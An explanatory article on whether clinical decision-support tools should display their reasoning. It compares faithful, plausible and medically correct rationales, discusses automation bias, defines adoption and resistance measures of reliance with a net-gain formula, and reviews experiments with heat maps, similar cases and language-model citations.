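# Should clinical decision-support tools show clinicians their reasoning?

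## What decision-support tools show, and how their effect is measured

Clinical decision-support tools are programs that give a clinician a warning, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient. Computer versions date from the 1970s, when they connected poorly with other hospital systems and were rarely used outside universities. Many now run inside the electronic health record, the software in which clinicians read charts and place orders. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the early tools already raised the question of who is at fault when a doctor follows a recommendation that the system cannot fully explain.

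Many tools now display a reason with their output. This reason, called a rationale, can be anything from a one-line rule to several paragraphs of argument. Supporters expect rationales to help clinicians catch a tool's mistakes, while critics worry that a convincing rationale will lead clinicians to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught. The display also matters legally in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) leaves software outside medical-device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

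### Three families of tool

The oldest kind of tool follows if-then rules that people write in advance. Under a typical rule, if a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and a doctor orders an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, the tool displays a bleeding warning. Drug-interaction alerts like this one are among the most common kinds of decision support, according to Sutton and colleagues, though hospitals' systems differ considerably in which interactions they flag and whether the alert interrupts the doctor's work.

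A second family consists of statistical models, which developers fit to past records or images to output a risk or a label. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes one that analysed calls to the emergency line in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher, without showing a rationale, when a call resembled a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and did so faster. In a randomized trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. Hildt thinks the missing explanation may have played a part, along with poor training and frequent false alarms, but nobody has tested which of these mattered.

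The newest family is language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so they can take a question in ordinary words and answer it in prose. One example is CORA, a research system for skin disease that Chanda, Wies and colleagues built and tested in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). It returns an answer together with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook.

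### The forms a rationale takes

Some rationales are part of the computation that produced the output, while others come from a separate procedure that runs afterwards and can misdescribe that computation. The same kind of display can come from either source.

A rule-based alert is produced entirely by the rule that fired, so a screen that lists warfarin and the antibiotic shows what triggered the warning.

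A feature list ranks the items of patient data that raised or lowered a prediction. Some risk scores are simple sums, such as two points for age over 75 plus three for low blood pressure, and the list shows the points for each item. More complex models have no such sum, so developers often use a method called SHAP to estimate each item's contribution after the prediction is made. SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when the item is added, across every order in which the items could be added. An exact calculation for 20 items involves more than a million subsets of those items, so the software usually takes shortcuts.

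A heat map colours the parts of an image that are supposed to have driven the output. One way to make it is LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one around a single case. The software hides different patches of the image, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches were visible. It then colours the patches with the largest weights. Other methods trace signals back through the network's internal layers, but they too run after the model has produced its output.

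Hildt gives an example of how hard such maps can be to interpret. A research team trained three networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia, and each reached an accuracy above 82%. LIME marked partly different brain regions for each network. The maps alone cannot show whether the networks used different regions or LIME described some of the networks inaccurately.

Similar past cases can also be either the basis for a tool's output or an addition made afterward. Some tools match the new patient with stored cases and take the outcome from the closest ones, a design that *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)*, a 2025 systematic review, lists as case-based reasoning. The cases these tools show are the ones that determined the output. But a developer can also add a search function that retrieves similar images after an image classifier has assigned its label.

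Cited sources are an in-between case. CORA searches its library for the 50 documents closest to the question, and searches again, up to twice, if a language model judges the results insufficient. A ranking program picks the ten best passages, which go into the prompt before the question, with an instruction to answer only from them and to list the ones used. The passages are therefore an input to the computation, but the model generates the list of passages "used" as it generates any other text, and no step checks that the listed passages determined the answer.

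A language model computes each piece of text from all the text before it. A chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer, can therefore influence the answer, but it can also leave out something in the prompt that influenced the answer more. An argument that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Some systems produce the explanation with a second component, trained on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that such training favours convincing text and does not guarantee that the text describes the model's decision.

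### Faithful, plausible and medically correct

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two easily confused properties of a rationale. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reports what drove the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility in a way that does not require the model to be right. In medicine, it also matters whether the stated reason is medically correct. This is separate from faithfulness too, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by the researcher Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task.

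A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. A 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. She has pneumonia low in her right lung. An image model correctly labels her chest X-ray "pneumonia". A junior doctor sees the label and a heat map that marks one part of the X-ray.

| What the heat map marks | Plausible to this doctor? | Medically correct? |
|---|---|---|
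| A dense shadow low in the right lung | Yes | Yes |
| The blurred edge of the diaphragm below it, a real sign of pneumonia there that this doctor has not yet learned | No | Yes |
| A haze at the base of the left lung, which is only overlying breast tissue | Yes | No |
| A printed marker in the corner, showing that staff used a portable X-ray machine | No | No |

Each of these four maps could be faithful or unfaithful, and the screen would look the same either way. Suppose the marker drove the output because portable films in the training data came mostly from patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room. A map that marks the corner is then faithful, and it gives the doctor good reason to distrust the tool even though the label is right. A map that marks the right-lung shadow is plausible and medically correct but unfaithful. It does this woman no harm, but the next patient with a portable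 film may have clear lungs and get the same label, and the doctor will have had no reason to suspect the tool.

A doctor can judge whether a reason convinces her and check it against the film and her medical knowledge. But finding out whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output, requires experiments on the model.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of going wrong

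Trust is what clinicians say or feel about a tool, and reliance is whether they follow its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it is the best option available. Trust and reliance tend to move together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with following its advice at r = 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. A survey showing that clinicians trust a tool more when it displays reasons is therefore weak evidence about what they will do with its advice.

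Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not warn of it. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong warning or recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both. Compared with no decision support, correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Displayed reasoning is relevant mainly to commission errors, because a tool that gives no warning has no reasoning to show.

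The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions in a row to build credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures are not estimates of accuracy in ordinary practice.

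Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. When a system produces too many unimportant alerts, clinicians start to dismiss them all, including the ones that matter. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients encounter at least one potentially harmful drug combination, which suggests how often interaction rules can fire. Clinicians override an alert or recommendation when they dismiss it without doing what it advises. An override is not necessarily a mistake, since many alerts should be dismissed.

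### Two measures of reliance

A good rationale would make clinicians follow a tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures of this. For both, the clinician first answers without help, then sees the tool's advice, and then gives a final answer.

- Adoption of correct advice: of the decisions in which the clinician was at first wrong and the tool was right, the share in which the clinician switched to the right answer. The research literature calls this relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
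- Resistance to wrong advice: of the decisions in which the clinician was at first right and the tool was wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer. Its name in the literature is relative self-reliance, or RSR.

Both measures run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. A clinician who always followed the tool would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Neither measure counts decisions in which the clinician's initial answer and the tool's advice were both right or both wrong. If the clinician and the tool agree from the start, the final answer cannot show whether the clinician relied on the tool.

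In the CORA study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease (736 decisions in all), first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations in view. The counts below follow from the figures that Chanda and colleagues report.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right: resistance to wrong advice, 64.6% |
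| Clinician wrong at first | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right: adoption of correct advice, 64.3% | 44 decisions, of which none ended right |

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which sounds like plain good news. Yet in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. The average barely registers this, because those 48 decisions are under 7% of the total. If the physicians had given way in all 48, accuracy would still have come out at 78.4%, well above what they managed alone. An evaluation that reported only the average would have recorded a success, with physicians who never once held out against a wrong answer. (Forty-eight decisions is also a small base, and the 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 51% to 78%.)

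Averages can hide an improvement too. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a classifier. For half the participants, the classifier also highlighted the words that had weighed most in its prediction. Highlighting raised adoption of correct advice from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result, while resistance to wrong advice hardly changed. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, not a significant difference. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups, at about 4.4 out of 7, so neither a trust survey nor a comparison of final scores would have detected the change in behaviour. Average accuracy in any such experiment also depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong on the chosen cases. Here the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, although it was right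 86% of the time overall.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies that use other common measures, counting how often people agree with the advice or how often they change their answer after seeing it. Neither count distinguishes good advice from bad. Override rates don't either, unless someone also judges whether each alert was right.

The better measures are still uncommon in medicine. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. Thirty-three measured performance, mostly as plain accuracy. Only 13 split their results by whether the advice was right, and two measured how far clinicians agreed with wrong advice. The two-step design is now usual outside medicine, but 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed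 tested lay people, who may differ greatly from specialists in their ability to spot a bad reason.

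## The arguments for and against, and a way to calculate the trade-off

Ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists have argued for years about whether medical software must be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) sorted the arguments in 34 papers published over six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Much of that debate is about whether hospitals may use a tool that nobody can explain. A narrower question is whether a tool should show clinicians a reason for its output. Supporters make several claims for doing so, and some could be true even if others are false.

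### What supporters expect from a displayed reason

The main argument for showing reasons is that they let clinicians catch a tool's mistakes. A doctor who disagrees with a bare risk score can only decide whose judgement to prefer. If the screen shows that the score rests on one blood result, she can find out whether the laboratory mishandled the sample. Supporters often cite a model that treated asthma as protective in patients with pneumonia. Hospitals had given asthmatic patients aggressive intensive care, so fewer of them died, and the model learned the pattern without its cause. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) also describes a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. In both cases, however, people studying the model found the flaw, whereas a clinician would have to notice it from one patient's display.

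Supporters also expect clinicians to use a tool more if it shows its reasons. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular staff, describes missing explanations as one of the main barriers to adoption. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown, but Yoon and colleagues point out that drugs go through a standardised testing process that the profession knows well, and that machine-learning tools do not yet have an equivalent process. Greater uptake means more reliance on the tool, which benefits patients only if the tool is right often enough when it and the clinician disagree.

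The claim about accountability concerns both patients and courts. Some supporters argue that patients cannot properly consent to, or contest, advice that nobody can explain to them. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors routinely obtain consent to treat illnesses whose cause is unknown. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. They argue that a doctor who could see and understand the faulty reasoning bears more of the blame than one who saw only the answer. They also describe a 2018 legal case in which a woman died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that decision-support software had recommended, although they were unsuitable for her. A court at first ruled for the doctor and the software company, after finding that a medical expert knew too little about programming, but the ruling was overturned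 on appeal. Showing a reason therefore tends to shift responsibility towards the clinician, which is fair only if she could judge the reason.

Showing a tool's reasoning might also teach clinicians. Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that where a model outperforms people, explanations of the patterns it uses could help them do better on later cases. The junior doctor in the earlier X-ray example might learn from a heat map what a blurred diaphragm can mean. She might equally learn a false sign from the map that marked breast tissue, and the display would give her no way to tell which lesson was correct.

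### Why critics expect it to backfire

Critics mainly worry that explanations persuade people whether or not the tool is right. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) collects the evidence for this worry before responding to it. In one experiment it cites, people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real content as when given genuine ones. In another, explanation software generated reassuring displays for untrained networks.

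Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 27 master's students to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. The students got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing a heat map or a written explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The rise was small, as was the group, but it came without any gain in accuracy.

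Reading a reason also takes time, and clinicians may see dozens of outputs in a shift.

A further objection is that current methods describe a model in general better than they explain a single decision. A developer who sees a hundred heat maps marking the corner of the film learns that something is wrong with the model, but a doctor cannot tell from one such map whether her patient has pneumonia. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), whose critique Hatherley and colleagues set out to answer, stress that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept it. Fok and Weld likewise think that explanations may be better suited to developing and auditing models than to individual decisions. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test in which seven heat-map methods did worse than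 human experts on chest X-rays covering ten conditions. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, said in remarks published by The Decoder that such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that critics hold software to a standard that people do not meet. Human experts often give reasons that differ from how they actually reached a judgement, and their explanations can also be biased or cause overconfidence. Scientists also learn a great deal from simplified models that are literally false. These are good arguments against the claim that an approximate explanation must be useless, but they leave open whether a particular display helps a particular group of clinicians. Hatherley and colleagues call for more research on when such displays help.

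### The comparison with unexplained medicines

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London made an influential case against requiring explanations. London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Testing showed that both drugs work. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that this was false. London concludes that a hospital which chooses a less accurate tool because people can understand it will miss diagnoses that a more accurate tool would have caught.

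Critics answer that a drug's effects carry over from one hospital to another more dependably than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Another critic they quote says a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she weighed, and could decide not to prescribe it if the trials had included few patients of that age. Blackman and Veerapen think good information about testing answers both objections. If the developer describes the patients in the training data, a clinician can compare her own patient with them without knowing how the model reached its output.

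London has a harder time answering the objection that an accurate model helps patients only if clinicians act on its output. In the Copenhagen trial, a model that outperformed the dispatchers did not significantly improve their performance.

The two sides also disagree about whether understandable models have to be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says they don't. Blackman and Veerapen argue that understandable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but hospitals choose among the models that developers have built from limited data, and an understandable model may be just as accurate as the others available.

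London's argument only partly applies to whether a tool should display its reasoning. A developer can add a heat map or a written rationale to an accurate tool without changing its outputs, so the tool loses no accuracy. But the argument's standard of proof still applies. If doctors should judge aspirin by its results, they should judge a displayed rationale by whether clinicians make better decisions with it.

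### When checking is cheaper than deciding afresh

Fok and Weld predict that a reason will improve decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem again.

Their main example is a maze. A program reports that the maze has a way out, but a person given only that answer has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the program also draws the route, she can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the good routes and spends her effort on the mazes where the program failed. Together they can do better than either alone, even if the program is less accurate than she is. The check cannot show that a maze has no way out, because a bad route does not rule out a good one.

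A drug-interaction alert that names warfarin and an antibiotic is like the maze, because the doctor can check the medication list to see whether the patient takes both. A list of the features behind a prediction usually does not let the doctor check the prediction itself. If a tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and lists a fast pulse and a high lactate level, the doctor can confirm both and still not know whether the patient will develop sepsis. The tool may give a credible reason for a wrong prediction. A doctor who notices a bad reason has to work out the answer from scratch, because the prediction may still be right.

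Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments, only one of which concerned a treatment decision. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed checking, people with the explanation outperformed both the AI system alone and people alone. People with the explanation also outperformed both in three of the other 24, but so did people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, the classification illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

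Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a version of this trade-off in five maze experiments with 731 people. They assume that people weigh the effort and reward of solving the maze, checking the program's answer, or just accepting it. On easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder ones, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, because it made checking much less work than solving. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

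Even an easy check doesn't help if people skip it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI fact-checker's verdicts or do more research, with the source documents one click away. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether or not the verdict was right. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation, and went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. A tool that shows both an explanation and its sources, as many medical language models do, may therefore discourage clinicians from checking the sources.

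### A test with logic questions

Cohen and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The 80 participants were university students in science and technology, so the results may not transfer to clinicians. Each participant answered ten questions with the help of an AI system that was right on six of them. Every participant saw the system's answers, and three of the four groups also saw additional information.

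| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The middle columns separate good advice from bad, but they don't measure adoption and resistance, because the students gave no answer of their own before they saw the AI's. The language model's explanations helped with both good and bad advice. The students who saw those explanations were the only group to beat the AI system's own score of 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI system's errors.

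The same team gave 100 other students visual puzzles, again with an AI system that was right on six out of ten. Students without help scored 24.6%, and those who saw the system's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The kind of extra information shown with the answer made no significant difference to these scores. When the system was wrong, students shown written explanations found the right answer in only 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

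The verification argument may explain this contrast. A student can test an LSAT argument using only the text of the question, and the explanation is also in words. To test a verbal account of a visual puzzle, the student must turn it back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but they used a different AI model for the logic questions, so they cannot say which difference mattered. The result is also slightly awkward for Fok and Weld. They had classed the written explanations in an earlier logic experiment as not allowing a check, and that experiment supplied the expert explanations used here. Whether people can check a rationale evidently depends on both the task and how well the rationale is written.

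Clinical work includes both kinds of decision. A quoted passage can largely settle whether a guideline advises against a drug in kidney failure, which is a question about a text, but not whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

### Calculating the trade-off

A rationale that makes clinicians follow a tool more often will usually correct some mistakes and cause others. The two measures of reliance make it possible to count both. Let *a* be the number of decisions in which the clinician is at first wrong and the tool is right, and *b* the number in which the clinician is right and the tool is wrong. The number of right decisions that the tool adds is then:

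**Net gain = a × adoption − b × (1 − resistance)**

The first term counts corrections of the clinician's mistakes, and the second counts harmful reversals of her right answers.

The formula assumes that nothing changes in the remaining decisions, where clinician and tool are both right or both wrong. This is nearly true in the CORA study of skin disease. With 110 corrections and 17 reversals, the formula gives a net gain of 93, while the physicians gained 87. The difference is six decisions in which a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. A strange rationale for a right answer could make such cases more common.

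Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the clinician alone is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The clinician is wrong in 200 decisions and the tool is right in 90% of those, so *a* is 180. The tool is wrong in 100 decisions and the clinician is right in 80% of those, so *b* is 80. Suppose also that adding a rationale raises adoption from 50% to 65% and lowers resistance from 80% to 60%.

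| | Answer only | Answer and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 180 × 0.50 = 90 | 180 × 0.65 = 117 |
| Harmful reversals | 80 × 0.20 = 16 | 80 × 0.40 = 32 |
| Net gain | 74 | 85 |
| Right decisions out of 1,000 | 874 | 885 |

Accuracy rises by about one percentage point, while harmful reversals double. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a reversal does compared with the good a correction does. The rationale adds 27 corrections and 16 reversals, so it has a net benefit only if one reversal counts as less than about 1.7 corrections (27 ÷ 16). A hospital might well set the ratio higher, for instance if the tool tends to fail on rare and dangerous conditions, or if the hospital thinks causing an error is worse than leaving one uncorrected. If the mistakes are equally serious and only the total matters, the ratio is one and the rationale is worth having.

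A clinician who always followed the tool would be right 900 times, more often than in either column. In this example, the rationale makes clinicians more likely to follow the tool but no better at judging when it is right. If the rationale had raised adoption to 65% and left resistance at 80%, the net gain would have been 101, and the clinician with the tool would have narrowly outperformed the tool alone.

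The result also depends on the clinician's ability. The next table shows the result for clinicians of different ability, with the same changes in adoption and resistance and a tool that is still right 90% of the time.

| Clinician alone is right | a | b | Extra corrections | Extra reversals | Benefit vanishes if a reversal counts as more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360 | 60 | 54 | 12 | 4.5 corrections |
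| 80% | 180 | 80 | 27 | 16 | 1.7 corrections |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 13.5 | 18 | 0.75 corrections |

A display that clearly helps a beginner can therefore make a specialist's decisions worse, even when a reversal is given no more weight than a correction. In practice, specialists would probably keep their right answers more often than beginners, which would reduce the difference.

The assumption that physician and tool err independently is often false, because some cases are hard for both. In the CORA data, both were wrong in 44 decisions, whereas independence would predict about 27. Shared errors reduce *a* and *b* by the same number, which can change the balance considerably. With 40 more shared errors in the worked example, *a* falls to 140 and *b* to 40, and the break-even figure rises from 1.7 to 2.6. A hospital therefore needs to count the two kinds of disagreement in its own cases, because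 it cannot calculate them from the accuracy of the tool and of its staff.

The formula leaves out the time clinicians spend reading rationales and anything they learn from them. If each rationale in the worked example took 20 seconds to read, 1,000 of them would take more than five and a half hours, or about half an hour for each of the 11 extra right decisions.

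## Randomized experiments with heat maps, feature lists and similar cases

To use the net-gain formula, a hospital needs to know how much a rationale changes adoption and resistance. An ideal experiment would show some clinicians only the tool's answer and others the answer with its rationale, include a known share of wrong answers, and measure adoption and resistance in each group. Most experiments on heat maps, feature lists and similar cases fall short of this in at least one way.

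### Heat maps from a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways).

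Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Another six cases included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biased models. One always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, another of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third of COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these models, which gave the standard predictions for the other two diagnoses.

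| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance much more than the standard ones helped it. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from a worsening of 2.7 points to an improvement of 7.2. The maps may therefore have done slight harm, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. With the standard model they added 1.5 points, which is also small relative to the uncertainty. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that heat maps either protect clinicians from a biased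 model or make the problem worse.

The maps could have revealed the bias in some models but not in others. There was a visible clue in the maps from the age-biased model, which the researchers had trained to predict age and then presented as predicting pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of these maps, with colour over the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae. Bones lose density with age, but pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a clinician who studied the map had good reason to ignore the prediction. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it.

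The other two biases were probably harder to see. If a model responds to body size, its heat map might mark the soft tissue around the chest, which would look odd, but the reader couldn't tell why from the map. An image filter can change the whole film, while a heat map can only show which areas affected the model's output. The pooled result therefore includes clinicians who may never have had a clue to the bias, as well as those who overlooked one.

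The map highlighted the bones, and the clinician had to infer from this that the model was responding to age. A feature list would have stated "age 84", but that might have worked less well, because pneumonia is more common in old age and the reason would have looked sensible, whereas colour over the collarbones looks wrong. A map that accurately shows a bad reason should be most useful in cases like this one and the earlier X-ray example with the printed marker, but here it made little measurable difference.

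### Highlighted regions compared with similar cases

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of rationale in an experiment summarised in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of the 220 were residents, who are still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice, supposedly from an AI assistant, that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the area said to have led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with text stating that the tool had found the two images similar.

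| | Box around the region | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The advantage of boxes when the advice was right is statistically clear, but their small disadvantage when it was wrong could easily be chance. If both differences were real, boxes would give better overall accuracy as long as the tool was wrong less than about three quarters of the time. Neither display did much to stop people following bad advice, since roughly three quarters of the readings with wrong advice ended in a wrong diagnosis. Nobody saw the advice without a rationale, so the experiment cannot show whether either display was better than advice alone.

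The individual cases suggest how the boxes helped. On a film with a rib fracture, which is easy to miss, 64% of readings were right with a box and 46% with a similar case. On a normal film that the tool wrongly labelled as pneumonia, 6 of 28 readings were right with a box, against 11 of 28 with a similar case. Pointing at a spot seems to help when there is something there. (On the rib-fracture film, however, readers resisted wrong advice slightly more often with a box, which is a reminder of how small these groups are.)

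The physicians did not seem to notice that the display had affected them. They rated the advice about equally useful with either rationale, and their confidence in their diagnoses hardly differed. Yet they agreed faster when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. Their measure does not quite support that interpretation, because it combines agreement with speed and does not record whether anyone checked the advice. A box is also quicker to check than a second X-ray. The result for wrong advice is still worrying, since effective quick checks would have led to more disagreement.

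When the tool's advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes only if the tool reported high confidence, while radiologists did better with them only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence cases, so the non-radiologists may have responded to the reported confidence, the tighter boxes, or both.

### Highlighted regions compared with plain advice

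*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) did include advice without a rationale. The study's 222 physicians read chest X-rays with a written diagnosis, and some X-rays also had a mark showing where to see the problem. Labels attributed the advice to either an AI system or a human radiologist. The marks improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%, a statistically significant gain that brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.41% was not significant, although the marks seemed to help them considerably on one difficult X-ray.

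All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so the net-gain formula had no harmful reversals to count, and anything that made physicians follow the advice more often could only improve their score. The result therefore can't show whether the marks helped physicians see the disease or merely impressed them. The analysis also covered only six films, because one was normal and a technical fault removed the marks from another.

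A later trial on brain scans used both correct and incorrect AI advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 CT scans. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan once without AI, once with only the AI's prediction and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved performance and confidence, particularly on the harder scans with bleeding.

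The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives some of the figures. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, who included other physicians and medical trainees. The AI was right on 80% of scans. When annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those of unaided reading. For a reader who is normally right on 80% of scans, that would mean about 88%. This gain includes the benefit of being told the right answer, so it overstates the effect of the annotations. Reading time did not fall significantly.

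The researchers found that ignoring right advice reduced performance more than following wrong advice. That partly reflects the mix of scans, because each reader had 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. Most tools in use should also be right more often than wrong, so the finding matters in practice. But counting right and wrong diagnoses gives a missed bleed and a false alarm the same weight, even though they have very different consequences for a patient.

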